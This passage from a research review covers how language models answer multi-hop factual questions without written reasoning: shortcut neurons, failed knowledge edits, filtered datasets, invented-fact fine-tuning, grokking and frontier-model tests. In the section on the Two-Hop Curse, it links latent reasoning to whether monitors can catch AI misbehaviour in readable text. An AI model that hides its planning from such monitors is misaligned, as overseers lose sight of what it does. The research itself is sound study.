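Overlap is lower for pairs that often appear together, as the shortcut explanation predicts. It is also generally higher with CoT, so Ju and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts less when they write out their reasoning. But the differences are tiny, and at the lowest cut-off CoT slightly reduces the overlap for the rarer pairs. More than 90% of the single-hop neurons are missing from the multi-hop set in every condition. If missing neurons indicated a shortcut, these results would mean that CoT hardly reduces shortcuts.

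Another problem with the CoT measurement is that GPT-J may only be copying a name from its own text. In the worked examples it imitates, the reasoning states the final answer, and the model then repeats it after the word "Answer". Ju and colleagues measured the neurons at that repetition.

### Edited facts that leave the old answer in place

Shortcuts matter more when a fact changes. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games and also directly associates those Games with Asia. If someone edits the model's stored fact so that the host is France, the model should name Europe as the host continent. But the edit doesn't change the direct association, so the model may still answer "Asia".

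Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT (which extends ROME to many facts and several layers) and MEND (which trains a small network to compute the weight changes). They then asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They blamed a shortcut when the model answered every single-hop question correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question.

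The model still gave the old answer for at least one wording in 15 to 24% of edited cases and for all three in 9 to 12%, depending on the model and method. The abstract attributes about 20% of the failures to shortcuts, but the percentages here are shares of all edited cases. The cases where the model gave the old answer for all three wordings also had the highest average co-occurrence counts. That fits the shortcut explanation, although a few very common pairs could account for much of those averages.

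A model can still give the old answer after an edit without taking a shortcut. In one test case, the edit makes Jack Dorsey a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO. In Llama 2 7B, ROME wrote the new fact at layer 6, under a key computed from Dorsey's name. The question doesn't contain his name, and Biran and colleagues first decoded bridge entities in this model at around layer 9 on average. If a representation of Dorsey forms only after layer 6, the edit has no effect, and later layers may still supply his original citizenship. The model would then have used both hops to reach "United States".

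*CaKE* (2025) describes this failure and reports that ROME works worse on second-hop facts than on first-hop ones. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a related editing method, AlphaEdit, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 46 to 53% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but 2 to 12% when its subject was an unnamed bridge entity, as Dorsey is here. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes writing the same fact into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that a copy is available wherever it is needed.

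Edits to the first hop can fail for a different reason. Shi fine-tuned the models on new facts, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked 213 two-hop questions that depended on them, such as who that person's head of state is. The models could state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Before the edit, they had answered 51 to 54% of the same questions correctly based on the original facts.

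Shi then examined the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Fine-tuning had taught Qwen2.5-7B to name the new entity, such as "Japan", but the model usually didn't represent that entity at this point in the question. The state at layer 24 was closer to the model's normal representation of the new entity than to that of the old one in only 38% of questions.

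In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing only that hidden state with the model's own representation of Japan raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Using the representation of the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is good evidence that the second hop still worked but started from the wrong country. A direct association between the person and the old head of state would not explain why replacing the country helps so much.

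Shi also trained models to make the descriptive phrase resemble the new entity. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, more than it had with its original facts. Any direct associations the model had were evidently too weak to block most of the new answers. But Shi's main results come from fine-tuning, so they don't show how many of the old answers that Ju and colleagues found had the same cause.

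### Erasing the association

Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than ten times, they zeroed the neurons that supported the original answer in all three wordings of the multi-hop question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model gave the old answer or the correct new one to at least one wording.

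| | Old answer, before erasing | Old answer, after | New answer, before erasing | New answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 | 17.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEND | 31.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 32.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 29.3 | 22.1 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

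In Llama 2, erasing the neurons made the old answer considerably less common, but the correct new answer became only slightly more common, and with MEND it became rarer. The share of cases that a model got right in all three wordings fell in five of the six rows. If the shortcut had been the only thing keeping the model from following the right chain, removing it should have produced many more correct answers.

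The method selects neurons that make the old answer more likely, so setting them to zero should suppress that answer whether the model reaches it directly or through an outdated fact. Erasing neurons that support the same answer to an unrelated question would be a useful control. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) presents "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last entities as a frequent cause of failed edits, which is more than this experiment establishes.

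### Questions that rule out shortcuts

Researchers can choose questions that allow few shortcuts instead of identifying shortcuts afterward. Yang and colleagues did this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which introduced SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 questions.

They started with facts from Wikidata and left out pairs of relations that tend to link the subject directly to the answer, such as a novel's main character and that character's creator. They also removed questions whose answer was connected to the subject in some other way. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly answer "the United States" just because she is American, without recalling that she was born in 1984.

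To remove questions where a name gives away the country, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name of the person or university, and dropped the question if either model guessed correctly. The International Graduate School of English stayed in because its name doesn't suggest that it is in South Korea.

Yang and colleagues' strictest rule was to keep a question only if no document in six public training corpora mentioned both the subject and the answer, under any of their recorded names. Together, the corpora contain about 4.8 billion different documents.

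Some shortcuts depend on the model, so the researchers checked for them during the test. When a model answered correctly, they removed the subject from the question and asked again, as Biran and colleagues had done. The Einstein question, for example, doesn't count for Qwen 2 72B, because the model could answer it without Turid Balke's name. The researchers also excluded answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first or listed several possibilities.

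The resulting score, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, among those where it answers each hop correctly, leaving out the excluded questions. It equals one minus the compositionality gap on questions with fewer shortcuts. The check for guessing excludes only questions the model answered correctly, so it can lower the score but never raise it. For example, Qwen 2 72B may have worked out Balke's birth year and recalled the 1921 prize winner, but the question is excluded because the model would have said "Einstein" regardless.

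### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and found a striking contrast between types of question. Much stronger models have since overtaken the best two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity is a country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are low because the bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on a dataset split evenly between the two types. A single score for how well a model combines facts therefore means little unless the reader also knows the mix of questions.

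The country result is also narrow, because 123 of the 166 questions ask for a national anthem. In an example that Yang and colleagues kept out of the dataset, Qwen 2 72B was asked for the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based, and it correctly answered "Nokor Reach", the anthem of Cambodia. Most of the year questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or the Masters golf tournament. In another example from outside the dataset, the same model correctly gave 1946 as the year Nyenrode Business University was founded and Hermann Hesse as the winner of the 1946 Nobel Prize in Literature, but it answered "Albert Camus" when asked who won the prize in the year Nyenrode was founded.

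Country and year questions therefore differ in their second hop as well as their bridge entity, so the scores can't show whether models have trouble identifying a year internally or using it to look up a prizewinner. In a Patchscopes test on Mistral 7B, the bridge entity could be decoded more often when it was a country, which suggests that identifying the year is part of the problem. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about countries combined more often during training, but say that nobody has tested this.

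For GPT-4o, CoT raised the overall score from 7.6% to 92.8%, and scores with CoT varied much less between countries and years. Models almost never got a question right without CoT and wrong with it. The dataset excludes most direct associations, so models can't have gained this much by using or avoiding them. CoT must have helped the models recall or combine the facts, at least for years.

Writing the bridge entity seems to be the important part of CoT. In 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with CoT, it had written the wrong bridge entity. Without CoT, it scored only 6.1%, even when the instructions told it to think step by step only internally and pointed out that it needed the birth year.

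The researchers also built a comparison dataset with nearly the same mix of relations but none of the safeguards. Average scores on it were about three times as high. Shortcuts probably explain much of that difference, but perhaps not all. Subjects that share documents with the answer also tend to be more famous, and models may recall and combine facts about famous people more easily. Ju and colleagues' comparison of common and rare pairs has the same weakness.

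### How much the filter can guarantee

The developers of GPT-4o and Claude have not published their training data, so the 4.8 billion documents can only approximate it. Yang and colleagues therefore also searched Google for the subject and answer of each country question, and dropped the question if the two appeared together on a web page. Only five models had enough questions left to score, and their scores fell by a relative 3% on average. The high scores for countries are therefore unlikely to come from documents that the first filter missed.

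OLMo 7B is an open model, so every sequence it was trained on can be searched. A search found 110 questions for which the model could recall both single facts at some point in training, the subject and answer never appeared together in a training sequence, and the model didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly in at least one of 557 saved versions, and in 12 cases it did so only after learning both single facts. This is better evidence than a proxy corpus can give, but with so many versions, a few of the 13 answers could be correct by chance.

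Even a perfect search would exclude only direct co-occurrence. A model might associate a Cambodian university with Khmer words, and those words with the anthem's title, without identifying the country. Filtering also discards questions that a model might answer by combining facts even though a shortcut exists. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to use both methods at once. Lindsey and colleagues found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

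### Tests of shortcut use since 2025

Neuron-level results in the TFRKN study suggested that 28 to 44% of correct answers without CoT were shortcuts, but that range depends on an unreported threshold. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the intermediate answer directly. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on questions it answered correctly and recorded the intermediate answer's highest rank across layers.

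In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer either reached first or second place or never entered the top ten. The English opposite nearly always appeared first when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but the director's name almost never appeared when the model gave the birth year of a film's director. Whether the intermediate answer appeared in a task was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$), so the model can do well on tasks it appears to solve directly.

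Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a possible reason for the difference. A model stores one vector for each word it reads and another for each word it can write. In some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to each input's vector gives the vector for its answer. The better this worked for a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared ($r^2 = 0.65$). A model may therefore learn some two-step relations as a single step, which would be more general than memorising individual pairs of inputs and answers.

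Failing to detect the bridge entity inside a model is weaker evidence of a shortcut than detecting it is of step-by-step reasoning. Shi applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-7B at the phrase describing the bridge entity. In nearly all the middle and upper layers, the entity ranked in the top ten for at most 0.1% of facts. Yet the model answered about half of Shi's two-hop questions correctly, and patching showed that it relied on that phrase. Khandelwal and Pavlick anticipated this problem and found a similar pattern with Patchscopes and in an intervention on the intermediate answers.

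Planting a shortcut gives researchers more control. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested COCONUT, a training method that gradually replaces written reasoning with hidden states that the model feeds back to itself. The researchers used questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset that supplies the relevant text, and added cues to that text. A model trained with cues pointing to the right answers scored almost 100% when the test had the same cues, 13% when it had none, and nearly zero when the cues pointed to wrong answers. A model trained without cues scored slightly above 60% in all three tests.

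The share of errors that followed the cue rose from 20% after the first round of training, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second round, when hidden states began to replace the written steps. The researchers conclude that COCONUT encourages shortcuts. But the model had also seen the cues for longer by then, so a comparison with a model that kept writing its reasoning for as many rounds would help show whether COCONUT caused the rise. The cues were in the prompt, so the result may not apply to shortcuts between stored facts.

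Researchers also look for shortcuts by asking about the bridge entity separately. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a correct multi-hop answer from a model that fails one of the single hops. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on questions that required combining two documents in its prompt. The model answered the two-hop question correctly but failed to name the bridge entity at rates of 25% for Arabic and 33% for Chinese.

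The researchers then measured how much each document contributed to the answer in the English cases. The first document, which identifies the bridge entity, contributed even when the model couldn't name that entity. So a model that fails a single-hop question hasn't necessarily skipped that hop.

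## Models trained on two facts but not on their combination

Filters can make shortcuts rarer in questions about real facts but can't rule them out, because real names have too many associations to check. Invented facts avoid most of this problem. If a made-up person has a made-up birthplace, no text from before the experiment connects the two, so a model can't have memorised the answer. Experimenters also control which facts appear together in training and which combinations the model can practise.

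Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to existing language models, and other researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts alone. Both kinds of model can learn two facts perfectly and still fail completely to combine them.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and colleagues built 693 chains of three names. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, training them further on questions and answers about these people.

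For 450 of the chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with CoT and once directly. These examples gave the models a chance to learn how to combine a marriage with a birthplace. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the single facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which makes

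$$(450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

pairs in total. The test consisted of two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions with chain-of-thought. Without it, all four scored no better than chance, and Llama got none right. The models can't have misunderstood the task, because every test prompt began with 20 worked examples.

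A model could score zero and still have partly succeeded, for example if the correct city were often its second choice. To check for this, the researchers computed the loss on each correct answer, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. They then shuffled the correct answers among the questions and computed the loss again. A model with even a slight preference for the right city would have a lower loss on the real answers than on the shuffled ones. In Llama and Qwen, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders compute this loss for its models, so the researchers had only accuracy for GPT-4o. With CoT, GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o-mini, possibly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service taught it the facts less well, which makes its failure harder to interpret.

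Llama's success with CoT depended partly on having CoT examples in its training data. When Balesni and colleagues left them out, the model could still recall the single facts but did much worse on two-hop questions with CoT. When it answered without CoT, it stayed at chance on these questions whatever the mixture of training data.

### Two attempts to repair the failure

Balesni and colleagues point out that the order in which the models stored the two facts can't fully explain the failure. The models might have stored the marriage in a higher layer than the birthplace, which is the wrong order. But if each fact ended up in a random layer, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than zero.

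They also tried to make the model look up the facts in the right order by training roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers on the marriages and the next 12 on the birthplaces. The loss on two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The training also made the model worse at recalling the single facts, so it wasn't a clean test. It also doesn't guarantee that the upper layers can look up the birthplace of a spouse the model has worked out internally, because the name "Hay" always came from the text during training.

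The second attempt added a training objective for the layer-10 hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the spouse. In one version, this state had to resemble the input vector for the spouse's name. In another, it had to predict the name through the logit lens. The model learned to do this for the chains it was trained on but not for the test chains, so the experiment doesn't show whether having the right name at layer 10 would have helped.

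Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents an entity differently when it writes the name than when it reads it. When the model learns whom Russ married, it learns to form a hidden state that produces "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the state it forms on reading "Hay". Nothing in the training makes these two states alike, so the result of the first lookup may be useless as the start of the second. CoT avoids this problem because the model writes the name and then reads it.

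### One invented fact and one real one

The same models do better if they have seen the two facts together. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions without CoT. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on a document stating that Russ married Hay and Hay was born in Showing also learns to predict "Showing" after "Russ". When facts about three other chains separated the two facts, accuracy fell but remained above chance. With ten other chains, it dropped to chance, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers. Even that could come from association, since the model might assign a higher probability to any city in the document that mentions Russ. Guessing among those cities would have been a better baseline.

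Llama also had some success when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other chains. In this setup, the model can attend to both facts directly instead of recalling them from its weights. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting statements. A three-layer transformer they trained on the task also guessed for a long time during training, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

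The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues made up 17 small sets of facts that link fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama on these and asked, for example, who created her favourite language. The model had to get from Nadia to Scala using the new fact, and from Scala to Martin Odersky using what it had learned in pretraining, the original training on a vast body of text. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without CoT. If it needed the real fact every time, it succeeded on about

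$$0.20 / 0.65 \approx 31\%$$

of the questions for which it knew both.

Some of that success is probably guesswork. Shi later ran the same benchmark and also tested the models before fine-tuning them on the invented facts. Llama 3 8B scored 8% before and 17% after, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 9% to 11%. A model can sometimes guess a popular answer or take a hint from a name. Virtanen, for example, is a common Finnish surname, which would help if the question were about her country of birth. Llama's improvement over 1,380 questions is still too large to be chance, but Qwen barely improved.

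Shi's method trains the model so that its hidden state for the descriptive phrase resembles its hidden state when it reads the entity. This raised accuracy to 49% in Llama and 41% in Qwen, compared with about two-thirds when the question named the entity. The two objectives that Balesni and colleagues tried left Llama at 16 to 22%, even when Shi applied them at the same position and layer. These results support the mismatch explanation because accuracy depended on what the hidden state resembled, not just on whether it encoded the right name.

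The experiment with real facts also changed the researchers' conclusions. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the first version of the study, reported the failure with invented facts but did not test combinations of an invented fact and a real one. It described a "complete failure to compose separately learned facts" and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models. Such a limitation would have been useful for safety, because AI agents would have to do much of their planning in text that people can read. The revised version, which has a new title, describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. It also warns that artificial experiments can produce failures that don't reflect how developers train leading models, and recommends testing directly whether monitors catch misbehaviour.

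The new conclusion is right about what is possible, but a 20% success rate is far from reliable. The researchers also couldn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference, though they ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases. Experiments on transformers trained from scratch suggest an explanation.

### Grokking

Those experiments use a design from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, or 40,000 in total, written as strings of symbols rather than sentences. An eight-layer transformer learned every fact individually, along with many two-hop combinations.

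The combinations in the training data used only 95% of the facts, called the in-distribution facts. The model learned the remaining 5%, the out-of-distribution facts, only individually. Wang and colleagues then tested the model on new combinations of facts from each group.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%, so it had mostly memorised the combinations it had seen. When training continued for about 50 times as long, that accuracy rose to almost 100%, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. On new combinations of unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

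Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing to see what had changed. Early in training, the model mapped the question directly to a memorised answer. After grokking, layers up to the fifth found the bridge entity, and the layers above used it to look up the second fact. The model therefore has to store many facts twice, in the lower layers for first hops and in the upper layers for second hops.

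Two copies are still cheaper than memorising every combination. With 7.2 practised combinations for each of the 38,000 in-distribution facts, a model that memorises everything has to store

$$38{,}000 + 7.2 \times 38{,}000 = 311{,}600$$

items, while a model that combines facts needs at most $2 \times 38{,}000 = 76{,}000$. Training penalises large weights and so slowly favours the cheaper solution. The advantage grows with the number of combinations per fact, and so did the speed of generalisation in the experiments. At 18 combinations per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had even finished fitting the training data. But a fact that never comes second in a practised combination gives the model no reason to make the second copy.

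*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much information models of different sizes can hold. It found that transformers must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once with CoT. When the model writes out the bridge entity, that entity enters the network again at the bottom, where the first copy of the fact is enough.

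The long delay may not be essential. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking and this two-stage mechanism can each occur without the other.

### Which fact needs the practice

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of data and an eight-layer model to find out which of the two facts needs practice. They divided the test questions into four groups:

- Both facts had appeared in other combinations (Test-II).
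- Only the second fact had (Test-OI).
- Only the first fact had (Test-IO).
- Neither fact had (Test-OO).

After 3.5 million steps, accuracy was 100% in the first group and over 80% in the second, but close to zero in the other two. The model can therefore use a first fact that it has only seen on its own, provided that the second fact was combined with others during training.

The model also needs practice using a fact in the same position that a new combination requires. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed particular facts from the second position in every training combination but left them elsewhere in the data. The model then failed on new combinations with those facts in second position. The more often a fact had come second in training, the sooner the model learned to answer combinations with that fact in second position.

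To explain the success with unpractised first facts, Zhang and colleagues ran an entity-patching test. In a two-hop question, they replaced the layer-5 hidden state that represents the bridge entity with one from a different fact with the same answer. For the Holden question, this would be like taking the state for "General Motors" from a question about who makes another car. If the model represents the company the same way in both cases, it should still answer "Mary Barra".

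Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model began to answer correctly with states taken from practised facts, at about the same time as it began to answer new combinations of those facts. Later still, it began to answer correctly with states from unpractised facts, at about the same time as it began to answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers wrong, so the model depended on the state. The timing is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a first fact becomes usable once it leads to the same internal representation as other facts about that entity.

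The lower layers could therefore supply the bridge entity, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the failure in the layers above. They fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the earlier layer and $L$ the last. For single facts, the map was almost perfect from layer 5 onwards, which suggests that the upper layers had nothing left to look up. For two-hop questions, the fit at layer 5 was much worse, as expected if they did.

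Linearity is indirect evidence, but a second test gives the same result. The researchers blocked the last token's attention to the earlier position it needed, three layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference for single facts, because the model had already used the subject, but reduced accuracy almost to zero for two-hop questions.

Learning a fact on its own thus trains the upper layers to output an answer that is already present, but not to find that answer from a bridge entity. Wang and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, but both accounts lead to the same predictions.

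### Training the upper layers and reusing the lower ones

If this diagnosis is right, teaching the upper layers to look up the unpractised facts should repair the failure. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 states that represent each entity and relation, fed them into layer 6, and trained the top three layers to give the answer to each unpractised fact. Accuracy on two-hop questions that used those facts rose substantially, even though the model had not been trained on any such questions. The extra training took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original model, but it requires access to the model's internal states and a separate procedure.

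Their other repair is a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so each hidden state passes through the same four layers twice. A fact stored for the first pass is then available in the second as well. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights helps with unpractised facts, though The Decoder's *Transformer models grok their way to implicit reasoning* notes that the model generalised to these more slowly than to practised ones.

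The table gives the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for models in the style of GPT-2.

| | Standard model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the first practised | near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| Neither practised | near 0% | 84% | 66% |

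Elsewhere, they report lower accuracy for the looped model with invented facts, about 80% when only the second fact was practised and 60% when neither was. The figures in the table may come from a deeper model, since accuracy improved as they added layers. Both sets of figures show a very large improvement on unpractised second facts.

Sharing weights can help only if the second pass can use what the first pass produces, and the hidden states suggest that it can. In the standard model, the layer 5 state for the bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer 1 state for the same entity when its name was in the input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

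Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit without sharing weights, by training the upper four layers directly on the input vectors for each fact. This raised accuracy to nearly 100% when only the second fact was unpractised. When only the first fact was unpractised, however, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%, apparently because the extra training disrupted the common representation of each entity. Training the two halves separately brought it back to just 25%. The upper layers must therefore store the fact and also receive the bridge entity from the lower layers in a form they can use.

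Changing the training data can have a similar effect. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a trivial task in which the model reads a bridge entity's name and outputs the same name. This links the entity as an input to the entity as an output, and it was enough for models to combine facts they had only learned separately.

The real facts in the table come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts with accompanying text. Zhang and colleagues took the 100 best-connected people and everything linked to them, and trained the models on questions in ordinary language. To limit guessing, they allowed no answer to account for more than 20% of the combinations for any pair of relations, so guessing common answers can't alone explain the scores of 66% and 79%. They report no results for a standard model on this data, so the size of the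 looped design's gain over one is unknown. The models also learned only these facts, and the study didn't test the looped design after anything like ordinary pretraining.

### From artificial facts to pretrained ones

The results from small transformers fit those from Llama surprisingly well. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, none of the facts in the tested chains had been part of a practised combination, and standard models always fail in such cases. The models had practised combining facts about other marriages and birthplaces, but in the symbolic experiments practice with other facts doesn't help. When the second fact is real, the model may well have practised combining it with others during pretraining. Text about Scala often describes it indirectly, as in "the creator of the language that Spark is written in", and training on such phrases pushes the model to learn facts about Scala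 in its upper layers. This explanation is still a guess, like the similar one that Yang and colleagues offer for country questions, because no one has counted how often pretraining text uses particular facts in this way.

Llama was also trained on far fewer combinations per single fact than the small transformers. Each demonstrated chain in the study by Balesni and colleagues has two single facts and one combination, a ratio of 0.5. The symbolic experiments used a ratio of 7.2, and Zhang and colleagues put the minimum for grokking at about 5.4. Ordinary multi-hop datasets are closer to Llama's ratio. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, has a ratio of about 0.5, so Zhang and colleagues had to select an unusually dense set of real facts. Llama's complete failure may therefore show only that 450 examples are too few. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*,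 Yao, Du and colleagues found that the training data required grows exponentially with the number of hops.

The obvious next test is to reverse the semi-invented experiment by pairing a real first fact with an invented second one. If models need practice with the second fact, they should fail. Shi's results seem to contradict this. After fine-tuning on a new fact, models answered 81 to 89% of two-hop questions correctly when that fact supplied the final answer. But Shi trained each model on one changed fact at a time, for 40 passes, so the models may have learned to give the new answer to any similar question. Qwen2.5-7B's results suggest this, since after training it still correctly answered only 42% of the other questions about the same relation that it had answered correctly before.

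Failures with fine-tuned facts probably exaggerate how badly models combine the facts they learned in pretraining. Shi took facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, trained the model on them again without adding any information, and tested it on questions that combined them with other facts it knew. Accuracy fell from 75% to 57% after ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 89% with Shi's own method. Some of the fall may be general damage from the training, since the model also got worse at related single facts, but ordinary fine-tuning still left familiar facts harder to combine than pretraining had. Balesni and colleagues defend fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining by pointing to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. This happens with facts from either kind of training, which suggests that models store them similarly, but Shi's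 more direct comparison suggests that they store them differently.

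## Frontier models answering multi-step questions without written reasoning

The experiments with invented facts mostly used small models, and even GPT-4o did no better than chance when Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned it on the facts separately. Leading models do much better with facts from pretraining. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested the best models of the time on chains of real facts without letting them write any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Newer models have since outperformed Gemini 3 Pro, but Greenblatt's test includes several controls that help explain the failures.

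### Chains of ages, elements and states

A typical two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" It depends on two facts:

- (Nikola Tesla, age at death, 86)
- (86, element with that atomic number, radon)

The bridge entity is the number 86. One of the three-hop questions starts with the age at which the poet Alexander Pushkin died, asks which US state was that number to join the union, and then asks for that state's flower:

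- (Alexander Pushkin, age at death, 37)
- (37, US state that joined in that position, Nebraska)
- (Nebraska, state flower, goldenrod)

Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly. It failed the version that starts with the atomic number of nickel, 28, which leads to Texas, the 28th state, and its state flower, the bluebonnet. Those facts are hardly more obscure, and Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which three-hop questions the model could answer.

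Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and tried to keep the intermediate values just as varied. The linked facts have little to do with each other, so few pages are likely to mention both Pushkin and goldenrod. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which appears so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a model hardly needs a separate hop to connect them. These precautions make shortcuts unlikely, but they are less strict than the document searches by Yang and colleagues.

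The model had to answer immediately, and a response that gave any explanation first was marked wrong. The table shows results with and without filler tokens, here the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. For GPT-4, it shows the best result from several prompts.

| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
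| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On three-hop questions, GPT-4 did no better than guessing might, and Opus 4 did only slightly better. Opus 4.5 did worse overall than Opus 4, its predecessor. But it answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing, so it had the facts and could combine them that way. Greenblatt doesn't report the same check for the other models, so missing facts may explain some of GPT-4's errors.

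The intermediate answers in these chains are numbers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely combined facts correctly when the intermediate answer was a year, so Gemini's 60% is a large advance on this kind of question, although the two tests use different facts.

At least some models also do better when the facts are more familiar. When Greenblatt used only facts he expected to be more prominent, Opus 4's two-hop score with filler rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, and he couldn't establish why.

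On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. That is worse than one would expect if errors simply accumulated. A two-hop question has one link between facts, and Gemini got past it 60% of the time. If each further link had the same chance of success, its scores on three and four hops would be

$$0.60^2 = 36\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.60^3 \approx 22\%$$

The first figure is close to the actual 34%, but the second is far too high. The sudden drop at four hops could be because the model ran out of layers, but longer chains also use different kinds of facts, such as the day of the month on which an Oscar winner was born, so the drop may have other causes.

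### Whether Gemini was really answering immediately

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used the OpenRouter service to write the start of the model's reply and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back. The model could still have reasoned without the service returning the text. Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10% chance that this had seriously inflated the results.

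The four-hop results are the best evidence against hidden reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved more than 95% of four-hop questions when it reasoned in writing, so Gemini should also have done well on them if it had been reasoning without showing it. Greenblatt also limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and found that a much higher limit made no substantial difference. The unusual set-up could also have made Gemini perform worse. Anthropic's models let users turn reasoning off, so the Claude results don't have this problem, but their scores are much lower.

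### What filler tokens add

The filler contains no information about the question, yet it nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score and Opus 4's two-hop score. It can help because each filler token passes through all the layers and can attend to the question. The model can therefore do extra computation at those positions, and the last token can use the results.

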